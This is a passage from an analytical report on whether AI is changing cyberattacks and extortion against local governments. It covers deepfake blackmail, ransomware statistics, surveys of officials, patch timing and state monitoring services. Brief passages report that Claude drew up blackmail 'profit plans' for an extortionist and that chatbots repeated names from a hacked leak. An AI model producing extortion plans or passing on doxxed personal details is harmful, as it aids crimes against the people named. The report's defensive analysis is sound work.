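The clearest cases of AI use involve fabricated sexual images. In September 2025, Malaysian politicians received anonymous emails demanding 100,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency sum worth about US$100,000. The sender threatened to release a fake sexual video using one member of parliament's face unless he paid within three days, police said in Bernama's *Four Reports Of AI Video Blackmail Attempts Targeting Elected Officials Received* (2025). The communications minister counted at least ten targets, including himself, according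 to MustShareNews' *10 Malaysian politicians targeted in AI sex video blackmail, scammers demand S$127K*.

Public officers in Singapore received extortion emails with deepfake images in November 2024, and members of Hong Kong's legislature received similar ones the same month. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) said in *Extortionary Emails with Deepfake Images Sent to the Public Service* that nobody had reported losing money at the time, but someone who paid in secret might not have told the police.

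The Malaysian victims were national and state politicians, not members of local councils. A county councillor in Lincolnshire, England, faced the same crime without AI. Blackmailers sent a letter to the councillor's home demanding £10,000 within five days, or they would tell family, colleagues and the public that the councillor was a paedophile. They added that the rumour would stick even if it was false, according to Spalding Voice's *Blackmail threat to expose councillor as paedophile*. Police thought it was the same scam tried in the Thames Valley the previous year.

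Blackmailers were already using false accusations, short deadlines and threats to tell everyone before AI. AI lets them add a fake picture, which may frighten the victim more than a rumour would, and it cuts the cost of each attempt. As with the false permit fees, the lower cost could make the crime profitable even if very few people pay. A blackmailer can also threaten to release a video without having made one.

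Women's Agenda's *Schools are being blackmailed with explicit AI deepfakes of students* reports that criminals take photographs of pupils from school websites, use AI to turn them into abuse images and demand money from the school. The school would pay, but the children would suffer most if the images were published, and restoring a backup can't undo that harm. Britain's National Crime Agency has recommended that schools avoid posting pictures of pupils. That advice works whatever tool the blackmailer uses, but it doesn't protect pupils whose photographs criminals have already copied.

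### Stolen files and dossiers

Real secrets could be more dangerous than invented ones because the victim can't truthfully deny them. Claude's "profit plans" for the extortionist GTG-2002 included blackmailing people named in stolen files. GTG-50029 had a mailbox and donor lists that would have suited the same purpose, but Anthropic describes the group as publishing data for political reasons, not demanding money.

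A leak aimed at journalists suggests how widely such material can spread. In July 2025 an Iran-linked group published hacked files about five people who worked for the broadcaster Iran International, ranging from photographs of identity documents to intimate content. RRM Canada's *Iran-linked hacker group doxes journalists and amplifies leaked information through AI chatbots* found that views ranged from one to 225,000, depending on the platform. The social media campaign seemed to have stopped by early August, but six AI chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, were giving out details of the leak, including names. If a councillor's files were leaked in the same way, chatbots might continue to give details to anyone who asked.

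AI can also compile a dossier on someone from scattered records. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* reports that a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system that turned mobile phone data into dossiers. In China, a single religious affairs intelligence office replaced many teams of analysts and produced thousands of investigations a month. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper rather than changing whom governments target. The Istanbul company's Malaysian operation fabricated dossiers containing false allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups.

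Fafsearch shows how much one person can assemble from old breaches, although a blackmailer can't order a phone company to hand over its records. There is little evidence that anyone is doing this to blackmail local officials, but victims have good reasons to keep quiet, so there could be many more cases than we hear about.

Ordinary threats against officials are much better documented than AI blackmail. *'Highly volatile' threat landscape for November elections, new assessment finds* (Katersky, Pezenik and Margolin, 2025) reports that the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that helps US state and local governments with security, warned in November 2025 of the highest levels of political violence in the United States since the 1970s. The assessment covered the whole country, so it can't be used to compare how often councillors face AI blackmail and ordinary threats. But a threatening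 phone call costs nothing and needs no software, and an official who already fears violence may take a deepfake more seriously.

### Election offices

Counties and towns run most American elections, and people were probing their computers well before AI agents. On Election Day in 2024, election offices and their partners submitted about 50 reports, more than half of which involved scanning or password guessing, according to the Center for Internet Security's *2024 was the Most Cyber-Secure Election to Date* (2024). The center's *2024 General Election Incident Reporting Wrap-up* also lists phishing and threats of violence, but no successful break-ins to election systems.

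In June 2025, hackers whom officials believed to be affiliated with Iran broke into Arizona's online portal for candidates and replaced the candidates' photographs with a picture of Ayatollah Khomeini. They didn't compromise voter registrations or results, according to the Arizona Secretary of State's Office's *Day Late and a Dollar Short* (2026). Defacing a website is an old technique that doesn't require AI. The portal belonged to the state, but 13 of Arizona's 15 counties use the state's voter database as their main registration system, so a more serious break-in at the state office could have disrupted their work too.

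On 16 October 2026 the FBI and CISA warned of possible AI-powered attacks on election officials and voters in the midterms, according to EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026). Markovic (2026) reports in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* that the FBI also warned of scammers cloning candidates' voices to steal money and voter data. By then, federal help for election offices had shrunk. CISA had stopped funding the network that gave them monitoring and threat warnings, and sources in DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) described weaker cooperation with the states.

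Election Day, 3 November, was fairly quiet. One election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services, and a state office saw five spikes in traffic to its page for finding ballot drop boxes, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*. The spikes may have been attacks or just voters looking for drop boxes. By 9:30 that evening, analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation. Huseman (2026), in *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly*, also found small glitches but few major problems.

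The more visible disruptions were conventional. A bomb threat briefly forced voters outdoors at a polling place in Ohio, and equipment problems in New York and Florida prompted unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*. A real voting machine fault may be more useful to someone spreading a rumour than an AI-generated picture, because officials have to admit that something went wrong.

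AI's best-documented use in the midterms was in campaigning. By late October, researchers had identified more than 200 advertisements made with it, though their effect on voters wasn't yet clear (Dale Leal, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, 2026). No public evidence ties AI to a successful attack on a local election office in those elections, but it could have helped with the failed attempts without anyone noticing. Federal monitoring was also lighter than in 2024, which may partly explain why election day seemed quiet.

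## Counts of attacks on governments

Case reports show attackers working faster and handling more victims at once. If many attackers had started working this way, we would expect governments to suffer more attacks. Ransomware is the easiest attack to count, because the criminals advertise their victims. The number of recorded ransomware attacks on governments has gone up and down since early 2025, without a clear trend.

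### Up 13% or down 10%

Many news stories take their figures from Comparitech, a website that reviews security products and tracks ransomware attacks worldwide. Comparitech counted 187 attacks on governments in the first half of 2026, up 13% from 165 in the second half of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Agencies Falling Victim to Ransomware Daily, Warns Study* (2026). But the 2026 count was 10% lower than the 208 that Comparitech's *Government ransomware roundup* (2025) gives for the first half of 2025.

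Information Security Buzz reports that the 208 attacks were 65% more than in the first half of 2024 and 25% more than in the second half, which implies earlier totals of about 126 and 166.

| Half-year | Ransomware attacks on governments worldwide |
|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | about 126 |
| July to December 2024 | about 166 |
| January to June 2025 | 208 |
| July to December 2025 | 165 |
| January to June 2026 | 187 |

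Attacks are more common than they were in early 2024, but they haven't kept rising. Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* counts 294 attacks in 2024 and 374 in 2025. The 352 attacks in the year to June 2026 were about 20% above the 2024 total and 6% below the 2025 total. Most of the increase had already happened by August 2025, when Anthropic reported on GTG-2002, the criminal who ran an extortion campaign with Claude Code. Other criminals may have used AI before then without anyone noticing.

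Counts this small also vary by chance. If attacks happened independently and at a steady rate of about 175 every six months, one half-year would typically differ from another by about 19. The rise of 22 and the fall of 21 are both close to that, so neither is good evidence that the rate changed. The differences due to chance are probably even larger, because attacks come in bursts when one gang posts many victims at once.

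Ransomware attacks on all kinds of victims rose 11% in the first half of 2026, to 4,217, according to Comparitech's *Ransomware Roundup* (2026). Governments suffered 4.4% of them, down from 5% in 2025, so ransomware gangs don't seem to be shifting their focus to governments.

The second half of 2026 may be worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Surges in July After Q2 Lull* (2026) reported that July had the third-highest number of attacks in 17 months and that attacks on US organisations rose 31% from June. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) found that reported ransomware incidents rose 38% from the second quarter to the third. Both reports cover all sectors, so the increase for governments could be larger or smaller.

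### Claims that nobody confirmed

Comparitech calls an attack confirmed if the victim discloses that it involved ransomware, or acknowledges an attack that matches a gang's claim. It also counts claims that the victim never acknowledged. Victims had confirmed 89 of the 187 attacks in the first half of 2026. The other 98 may include both real attacks that victims did not disclose and false claims by gangs.

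False claims could explain much of the apparent fall since early 2025. According to Comparitech's *Q1* (2025), a review of the first nine months of that year, a group called Babuk claimed 26 attacks on governments, and no victim confirmed any of them. Babuk was the most active group in the first half of the year, ahead of Qilin, which made 17 claims, so Babuk made between 17 and 26 of its claims by the end of June. Without those claims, the 10% fall to early 2026 would be anything from a 2% fall to a 3% rise. The 2026 figures may also contain false claims, so removing only Babuk's could overcorrect.

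Unconfirmed claims also account for most of the earlier rise. Comparitech recorded 276 attacks in the first nine months of 2025, 41% more than in the same months of 2024, but victims had confirmed 147 of them, compared with 146 a year earlier. The confirmed count for 2025 was likely to grow, since some victims take months to confirm an attack. It is hard to tell how much of the rise came from additional attacks rather than from gangs exaggerating more.

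Comparitech revises its totals as it learns more. Its *Ransomware roundup* (2025) first listed 203 government attacks for the first half of 2025, of which victims had confirmed 93. The later total of 208 included 104 confirmed attacks. Attacks can also move from one period to another, such as when a gang claims an attack in January and the victim later dates it to December. The count of 187 attacks for early 2026 is recent, so it may be fairer to compare it with the original 203, which gives a fall of 8%.

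These problems are worse in other sectors. Government victims confirmed half of the attacks on them that Comparitech recorded in the first half of 2025, while businesses confirmed only 8%. Public bodies often have to disclose breaches, and residents notice when they can't pay a water bill.

### Ministries, museums and towns

The totals count a national ministry and a small town as one victim each. The government victims of 2025 included Thailand's labour ministry, the Hungarian National Museum, the State Bar of Texas and several Canadian towns. Attacks on small towns could therefore have doubled while attacks on national agencies fell, leaving the total much the same. A worldwide total can't show whether small governments make up a growing share of victims, which would be the clearest sign that cheaper attacks were bringing them within reach.

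The United States had 72 of the attacks in the first half of 2025 and about 58 (31%) in the first half of 2026. That is a fall of roughly a fifth, twice the worldwide fall, but the US figures still combine cities and counties with state and federal bodies. The country's tens of thousands of local governments and strict disclosure rules probably do more to explain its high count than its large population, which is the reason Infosecurity Magazine suggests. Population can't be the main reason, since India has about four times as many people and had nine attacks in the first half of 2025.

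Counts of attacks on governments can also miss attacks on their suppliers. In TechNewsWorld's *Local Governments Face Increasing Cyberattacks* (2026), Bob Maley of Black Kite, which assesses suppliers' security, says that a breach at one supplier affects 5.28 other organisations on average. He adds that a handful of companies run billing, court records and payment systems for hundreds of US counties and cities. When the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company, a list of ransomware victims might have recorded a single attack on a business. If AI helps criminals most with thefts like this one, much of its effect on local governments won't appear in the government total.

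### Smaller demands

Ransom demands seem to have changed more than the number of attacks. The typical demand on a government in the first half of 2026 was $100,000, a fifth of what it had been six months earlier. Maley thinks attackers are "pricing to what a small municipality can actually come up with" and making their money from a large number of victims. Cheaper attacks would allow this, because attackers could break even on smaller payments.

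Infosecurity Magazine calls the $100,000 a mean, while Maley calls it a median, with half of the demands higher and half lower. A median is much more likely, because one gang demanded $3.1 million from South Africa's Land and Agricultural Development Bank, which refused to pay. For the mean to be only $100,000 with that demand included, Comparitech would have needed at least 31 known demands, even if all the others had been $0.

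Comparitech usually learns the ransom demand in only a small share of attacks. In the first nine months of 2025 it knew the demand in 34 of the 276 attacks, or about one in eight. The average was $2.86 million where the victim had confirmed the attack and $478,315 where it hadn't. The $4 million that Qilin reportedly demanded from Cleveland's municipal court was among the five largest demands. With so few known demands, the median could fall sharply just because a few more small victims disclosed what they were told to pay.

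Demands on other victims have been falling too. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, puts the median demand at $698,000, down from $2 million two years earlier. Organisations with annual revenue below $50 million faced a median demand of about $140,000, so $100,000 would be an ordinary demand on a small organisation. But demands began to fall before criminals had capable AI agents, so better backups or tougher negotiation by victims could also explain the trend.

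Schools don't fit the pattern. University of Texas RSOC (2026), a university security centre, reports that attacks on schools fell in the same half-year, while the median demand across education rose 53% to $420,620. The education figure includes universities, which can pay much more than a small school district. Still, if AI had made small public bodies generally worth attacking, we might have expected demands on schools to fall too.

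Payments have become more uneven. In the second quarter of 2026, the median payment across all sectors was $150,000, but the average rose 176% in three months to about $1.88 million, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Criminals seem to be taking a few very large payments alongside many small ones. Lower costs for attackers might well explain this pattern, but so might two groups of criminals with different habits.

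### Did 72% of local governments pay?

Sophos found that 72% of state and local governments paid the ransom, the highest rate of any sector, compared with 48% overall. The figure covers only some victims, but a rate that high would give criminals a strong reason to attack more governments.

A research company hired by Sophos surveyed 2,158 technology and security managers whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. It asked those whose data had been encrypted how they got it back, and one of the answers was "we paid the ransom". The 72% therefore leaves out governments that stopped the attack before encryption and those that paid but recovered nothing. Across all sectors, attackers encrypted data in 56% of cases. If the same was true of governments, only about 40% of those attacked paid, which is the more relevant figure for a criminal deciding whether to attack.

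Sophos doesn't say how many of the 1,214 organisations with encrypted data were state or local governments. If the sectors were about equal in size, around 80 were, and the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. The respondents came from 17 countries and worked for organisations with between 100 and 5,000 employees, so a town with 20 staff couldn't take part. The answers also include those from state governments, which have much more money than most towns.

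Public evidence suggests that governments pay less often than the survey found. None of the ten public bodies attacked in North Carolina in the first half of 2022 paid, though the law forbade it, and Allan Liska's data suggested that public bodies were among the victims least likely to pay. An anonymous survey could pick up payments that governments have kept secret, but it could also attract managers with unusual experiences. The true rate probably lies in the very wide range between the survey's rate and the one in public records.

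### New York's two trends

New York State has more direct data because its local governments must report cyber incidents to the state within 72 hours and any ransom payment within 24 hours. Colin Ahern, the state's security director, presented the figures at the congressional hearing where Darby also testified. Ransomware incidents reported to the state fell from 14 in 2023 to none in the first four months of 2026. Over the same period, local governments needed more help with incidents of all kinds. The state's response team handled 157 local incidents in 2026 by 8 May, compared with 145 in all of 2025.

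The team handled about three times as many incidents on an average day in 2026 as in 2025. The reporting rule was less than eighteen months old when Ahern testified, so part of the increase must come from local governments reporting incidents they would once have dealt with alone. Ahern attributed the increase to both a growing threat and better reporting. Without knowing how many incidents went unreported before the rule, we can't tell how much each contributed.

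Incidents on the state government's own systems are a rough check, since a rule for local governments shouldn't affect them much. The state's technology office responded to 132 of these incidents in 2025, 45% more than in 2024. But it had hired more analysts and improved its detection, so it would have found more incidents even if attackers' behavior hadn't changed.

The fall in ransomware attacks is more convincing because mandatory reporting should have raised the count. If attacks had continued at the 2023 rate, we would expect four or five in four months, and the chance of none would be less than 1%. But if the rate had already dropped to three a year by 2025, four months with no attacks would happen by chance more than a third of the time.

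Ahern credits the fall in ransomware to the security services that the state shares with local governments. If those services now catch intruders before they encrypt anything, an attack that would have counted as ransomware in 2023 may count as an ordinary intrusion in 2026. The fall in ransomware and the rise in intrusions would then partly reflect similar attacks being classified differently. The ransomware figure might also exclude data extortion without encryption. Either way, New York's residents seem to have suffered fewer shutdowns, even if attackers were trying just as hard.

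### London and the summer of 2026

In late November 2025 a cyberattack disrupted services at three neighbouring London councils that shared some computer systems: Kensington and Chelsea, Westminster, and Hammersmith and Fulham. A count could record this as one attack or three, depending on its rules. The councils' public statements at the time didn't mention AI.

Several small American governments reported attacks the following summer. In Lancaster, Ohio, a city of about 42,000 people, ransomware notices began appearing on employees' screens on 6 August 2026. The city took its computers offline, which delayed card payments, but its emergency line and water service kept running. Three weeks later it had recovered about 90% of its data and programs, and staff thought security concerns might prevent them from restoring some of the rest (Topping, 2026, *Ransomware forces Lancaster, Ohio, to take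 city computers offline*). Circleville, another Ohio city, disclosed a separate ransomware attack that month. It said it had restored its systems without paying, but didn't say when the attack had begun.

Suisun City, California, fared worse when malicious software disrupted its emergency call routing, police and fire dispatch, and access to records early on 7 August. The city shut down its whole network, closed City Hall and declared a state of emergency. Police and firefighters could still respond because the county's dispatchers took over, as SC Media's *Suisun City, Calif. grapples with cyber incident amid rise in attacks* (2026) reports. There were signs of ransomware, but the city hadn't confirmed it. Coweta, Oklahoma, and Washburn County, Wisconsin, had recently suffered similar attacks.

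Neither Topping nor SC Media reports any use of AI. Lancaster hasn't disclosed how the intruders got in, who they were or what they demanded, so outsiders can't check whether AI was involved. A few attacks in one summer would be normal, since the United States averaged about ten recorded attacks on governments a month in the first half of 2026.

### Who linked 84% of attacks to AI?

In October 2026 CBS News reported a figure presented as a direct measure of AI's role, in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). The figure came from a survey by Semperis (2026), which sells protection for the systems that control employees' logins. According to *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026), the survey covered 1,200 technology and security workers whose organisations had all suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

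Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) says that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way", that 40% of respondents were victims of an AI-based attack, and that attackers exploited the AI agents or systems of 44% of victims. Semperis may have reached 84% by adding the other two figures, which would be correct only if no organisation belonged to both groups. The 84% also seems to include attacks in which the AI belonged to the victim. For example, an intruder who uses a stolen password to read a company's chatbot records has gained something from AI, but may not have used it to break in.

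The 40% figure is closer to what most readers would think the headline means, but it depends on what victims noticed or guessed, as does the FBI's count of AI-related complaints. Some of the survey's other results are also reasons to treat it with caution. For example, 19% of victims reported a physical intrusion by the attackers, which would be surprising for a crime often committed from another country.

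In an earlier working paper, from 2025, researchers at MIT's Sloan business school and the security company Safe Security examined about 2,800 ransomware incidents and put the share at 80%. They counted attacks by groups they classed as AI users, even without evidence that AI played a part in a particular attack. By that method, if one Qilin affiliate asked a chatbot for help, all of Qilin's attacks could count. MIT withdrew the paper after criticism from specialists including Kevin Beaumont, the researcher who had criticised Anthropic's report on Chinese hackers.

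Other surveys have asked vaguer questions. Proofpoint (2026), an email security company, reported that 65% of organisations hit by ransomware said AI had made the attack more effective. Victims could only know this if they knew how well the same attack would have worked without AI. But Proofpoint's strategy chief, Ryan Kalember, told Greenberg (2026) that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware", though it had improved the attacks that lead to it.

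Investigators who examine the evidence find much less. Baciu wrote in November 2026 that the 3AM attack on European schools was the first Bitdefender had investigated in which a person and an AI model seemed to share the work. This category is narrower than all attacks involving AI. Most ransomware affiliates may well use chatbots to write emails or fix code by now, while few let an AI agent run commands on a victim's network.

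### Why totals can't isolate AI

Even a perfect count of attacks wouldn't show how many AI had caused. Suppose governments would have suffered 200 attacks in six months without AI. If AI raised the number by 40% while better defences prevented 30% of the attacks, the total would be 196, almost unchanged even though AI had added dozens of attacks. A flat total therefore can't show that AI has no effect, but it does make a very large effect less likely, unless something equally large has offset it.

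A rising total would be just as hard to interpret. In February 2024 police seized the servers of LockBit, then the leading ransomware group, which may help explain the low total for that half-year. By early 2026 LockBit was active again and responsible for 7% of attacks on governments. Some of the rise since 2024 may come from criminals recovering from arrests and seizures.

Knowing how many attackers used AI wouldn't be enough to measure its effect either. If 84% of the attacks in early 2026 had involved AI, that would be 157 attacks, but the same criminals might have carried out nearly all of them without it, using phishing kits and stolen passwords. AI's contribution consists of the attacks that wouldn't have happened without it, plus any extra harm it added to the others. To estimate that contribution, researchers would need to compare attackers who use AI with similar attackers who don't,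 as in RAND's trial, or compare governments that AI-using attackers can reach with similar governments that they can't.

Changes in how attackers get in may be a better clue to AI's role than the number of attacks. Beazley Security found that attackers exploited flaws in internet-facing services in 28% of its ransomware cases in the third quarter of 2026, up from 14% in the second. The rise would fit with AI finding flaws faster, as Google's zero-day case suggests it can. But a single serious flaw in a popular product could have the same effect, and Sophos's surveys found a fall, from 32% in 2025 to 18% in 2026. If the increase lasts several quarters and involves many products, AI will become a more likely explanation.

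The most useful count for local governments would record each victim's size, how the intruder got in and how long they stayed. New York could collect this by adding a few questions to the reports its towns and counties already have to file.

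## What officials report and what their defences achieve

The *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* (2026) found that 47% of the people in charge of cybersecurity for US states doubt that they can protect their systems from AI-enabled attacks. NASCIO is the association of state chief information officers, and Deloitte is a consulting firm. Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level*, an article about small towns, schools and utilities, quotes the figure, but nobody from a town, school or utility answered the survey.

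### What state security chiefs think

The respondents were the security chiefs of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. Of these, 35% were "not very confident" that their state's data and systems were protected from AI-enabled attacks, and 12% were not confident at all. Those two answers made up 41% in 2024. With about 50 people answering each time, the increase is three people. The 2024 study found that security chiefs stayed in the job for less than two years on average, so in many states a different person probably answered each time.

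By another measure, the security chiefs had become less worried about AI. The share who considered AI-enabled attacks a serious threat for the coming year fell from 71% to 55%, while 78% were worried about breaches at suppliers and contractors. Both answers make sense if officials think an AI-enabled attack would be hard to stop but is less likely than a supplier breach. The survey began in October 2025, about six months before Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network, so the security chiefs might be more worried now.

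In the same survey, 63% of the security chiefs lacked confidence in the protection of data held by local governments and public colleges, up from 35% in 2022. That question covered both towns of 2,000 people and state universities. Asked about local governments alone, none of the chiefs were very confident, 45% were somewhat confident and 43% were not very confident. These ratings may reflect good knowledge of the counties, or they may be skewed because state officials hear from counties mainly when something has gone wrong.

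Summaries of the survey aren't always reliable. Axios describes the 63% as doubting their state's ability to protect the data of government agencies and universities. Deloitte's press release for the survey, *State CISOs Report Lower Confidence Across the Public Sector Cyber Ecosystem* (2026), says 26% of security chiefs were confident about their state's protection in general, but the survey itself says 22%.

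### Local officials and their budgets

Surveys that include local officials mostly show that these officials are short of money. Route Fifty's *Funding for local cybersecurity efforts is insufficient, survey says* (2023) reports a survey by the Public Technology Institute, which trains local government technology staff. In it, 64% of local technology executives thought their security budget was inadequate, almost the same as a year earlier. American City & County's *Are local governments prepared for AI?* reports that the institute's next survey found that concern about cybersecurity had levelled off.

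Two years later, the Center for Internet Security's *New MS-ISAC Report Reveals Growing Cyber Threats to Local Infrastructure* (2025) reported that 68% of state, local, tribal and territorial bodies lacked the budget for major security priorities. MS-ISAC, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, is the Center for Internet Security's network for giving these bodies threat warnings and security services. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they don't show a trend, but local governments were clearly short of money before criminals had capable AI agents.

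EY, another consulting firm, found in 2025 that state and local technology managers were worried about sophisticated AI-driven attacks and about threats outpacing their defences. Their worry is a poor measure of how often attacks happen, because it can come from news coverage. It may be a better measure of how weak their defences are, because they know details such as whether anyone has tested the backups.

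### Testimony from people who want money

At the House hearing in May 2026, officials from Tennessee, New York and Florida said attacks were becoming faster and more frequent. All three spoke for states and asked Congress to renew the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which pays for security projects. NASCIO shares that interest, and restoring the grants was its top request to Congress, according to *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026). Deloitte sells security services to states, and the Center for Internet Security was seeking federal money for MS-ISAC when it published its budget figure.

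These interests are a reason to look for evidence behind the broadest claims, though the claims may still be true, since a town with weak defences has good reason to ask for help. Darby, for example, told the committee that criminals and foreign states were attacking state and local governments at an "unprecedented rate", but gave no count of attacks. Florida's chief information officer, Warren Sponholtz, said that ransomware groups aren't always highly sophisticated and often get in with stolen passwords, through systems that nobody has updated or by tricking staff. The SamSam crew and its contemporaries used the same methods. Sponholtz's point deserves more weight than Darby's because it did little to help his case.

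The UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025) that AI would make parts of an intrusion faster and more effective, and widen the divide between organisations that keep up and the many that don't. It also thought that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. The forecast rests on expert judgement, and outsiders can't check the intelligence behind it. With less than a month until 2027, the prediction about automated attacks has held outside the laboratory, but only narrowly. AI models have taken over AISI's hardest simulated network by themselves, while JADEPUFFER, the best-known automated attack on a real victim, was much cruder.

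### The race to install updates

When a software company releases a fix for a flaw, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. They then have to write an exploit before most customers install the update. AI can speed up both steps. Meanwhile, a town has to work out which of its computers run the program, check that the update won't break anything and find a time to restart them.

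Attackers were exploiting security flaws faster than organisations fixed them even before they had AI agents. *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, found that the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days for flaws disclosed in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that CISA listed as under attack.

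New York's security director, Colin Ahern, told the House committee that AI had cut the time from discovering a flaw to having a working exploit from weeks to hours. He cited a commentary published by IBM, which is weaker evidence than a measurement across many flaws, but a simple calculation shows what such a change would mean. Suppose a town installs all its updates every T days, and attacks start D days after a flaw becomes public. If the flaw could become public at any point in the town's cycle, the chance that the town is still unprotected when attacks start is

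1 − D/T

or zero if D is longer than T.

| Time between updates | Attacks start after 32 days | After 5 days | After 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0% | 83% | 99% |
| 7 days | 0% | 29% | 96% |
| 1 day | 0% | 0% | 75% |

A town that updates monthly had already lost most of its protection when attackers needed five days. The drop from five days to six hours matters much more for a town that updates weekly, because its chance of being exposed more than triples. Darby told Congress that monthly updates were no longer enough. This calculation supports her, though monthly updates had probably stopped being enough around 2023.

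For towns that take months to install updates, the number of flaws attackers exploit matters more than how quickly they write each exploit. If AI doubled that number, these towns would be exposed about twice as often, even if each exploit took as long to write as before. Updates can't protect anyone from zero-day flaws. An exposed town may not be attacked, and many have probably gone months without an important update and come to no harm.

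### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language, runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). AI helped the defenders first, but word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would write an exploit before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

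By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). So attackers had a working exploit within five days, about the average Mandiant measured for 2023. There may have been no reports of mass attacks because enough sites installed the fixes or limited access in time, because the exploit was hard to use on ordinary sites, or because some intruders got in quietly and planned to return.

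Many towns have websites built with WordPress, which is written in PHP. If a town pays a company to host its site, the company may have applied the fix within hours without the town doing anything. A town that runs its own server needed someone to hear the news, realise that it applied to their site and act that week. A part-time administrator in a small town might not have known that the site used PHP. The BBC had staff who knew what to do, and it was able to restrict its site while they worked on the problem.

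### Thirty-seven minutes and two days

If a town can't install every update before attackers write an exploit, it needs to notice intruders quickly. New York State uses endpoint detection and response to monitor computers for its counties and local governments. By May 2026 the service covered 102,806 devices. Ahern put local governments' savings from the state's shared security services at more than $19 million over three years.

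He gave Congress two examples to show what monitoring can do. In 2024, someone at a county that had the service used a fake government form that installed malware on a computer. The service detected the malware, contained it and confirmed its removal within 37 minutes. A comparable intrusion in the same period took about two days to clear up at a county without the service.

This difference in response time matters whether or not the attacker uses AI. A response in 37 minutes could have interrupted the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates or the SamSam crew, who sometimes needed only a few hours, but a response in two days would have been too late.

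However, Ahern chose these two cases to illustrate the benefits of the service. At the county without monitoring, a person was giving commands inside the network, so that attack may already have gone further than the one at the monitored county. Counties that sign up may also have more capable staff. The 2,880 minutes measure how long the clean-up took, not how long the intruder had to steal anything. New York could provide much better evidence of the service's effect by publishing the typical response time for every county, whether or not it uses the service.

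The service seems to do a lot of routine work. During 30 days in 2025, it found and dealt with 1,178 incidents across New York governments, rating 509 as high severity and nine as critical. Only 40, or about 3%, needed a person to step in. That is encouraging for towns without security staff, although some of the incidents would presumably have come to nothing anyway. In more than a dozen other detections, criminals intercepted a user's login session, a method that can get around multifactor authentication. The service may also have contributed to the fall in ransomware reports to the state.

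How quickly a state can respond also depends on who has permission to act. One security chief in the NASCIO and Deloitte survey said the state's analysts often need a local official's approval before they can respond to an intrusion on the local network. The chief wanted software to act first and people to review its decisions afterwards. This would help at night, when no local official is available to give approval. But the software could also shut down an emergency dispatch computer because of a false alarm, so towns should agree in advance which machines the state may disconnect.

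### What Tennessee's scores measure

Tennessee has more data, but the measure is less direct. Darby reported that security "maturity" rose by 19.2% between 2023 and 2025 among 208 organisations that completed a national self-assessment in all three years. The state spent nearly all of its roughly $21 million in federal grants on local governments, paying for monitoring on 89,684 devices and training for 21,236 employees, among other things.

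The assessment scores each security practice from one to seven. A three means the organisation has a written policy, a four that it has partly documented standards or procedures, and a five that it is putting the practice in place or has formally accepted the risk of not doing so. Tennessee's average for detecting attacks rose from 2.98 to 4.05, the largest improvement of any area. On that scale, the average organisation went from having a policy to having some procedures written down. Some towns may have made much more progress than the average, and written procedures are useful in an emergency, but the score doesn't measure how many attacks were stopped.

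The organisations also graded themselves. They may have become better at filling in the form, and completing it made them eligible for grants. Those that took part for three years were probably keener on security than the rest of the more than 1,500 organisations the state had contacted. But new questions in 2025 may have lowered some scores, so the true improvement could be larger than the scores show. Without a comparison with similar organisations outside the programme, nobody can tell how much the participants would have improved anyway.

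Florida could run a fairer test. It buys security tools for local governments through a grant programme that had $30 million, $40 million and $15 million in its last three funding rounds. In the current round it received 226 applications, and about 90% of the applicants were willing to share security data with the state. If there isn't enough money for every applicant, Florida could choose some of the recipients by lottery and compare them with the applicants who lost. The two groups should differ only in whether they received the tools, and the shared data would show which group had more intrusions and how long the intrusions lasted.

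Some projects can reduce harm even if an attacker gets in. One Florida applicant wanted to change a water plant so that an important pump could keep running if its main controller failed or came under attack. It's hard to see how a better language model would help an attacker defeat this safeguard.

### Less federal help

Federal support for local defences has shrunk while AI has improved. CISA lost about a third of its staff in a year, according to the testimony. Ahern said that New York was getting fewer and poorer threat warnings as a result. Some officials also distrust the agency, which new staff alone wouldn't fix. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told the committee that Arizona's officials hadn't told CISA about the defacement of their candidate portal because they didn't trust the agency with details of the weakness.

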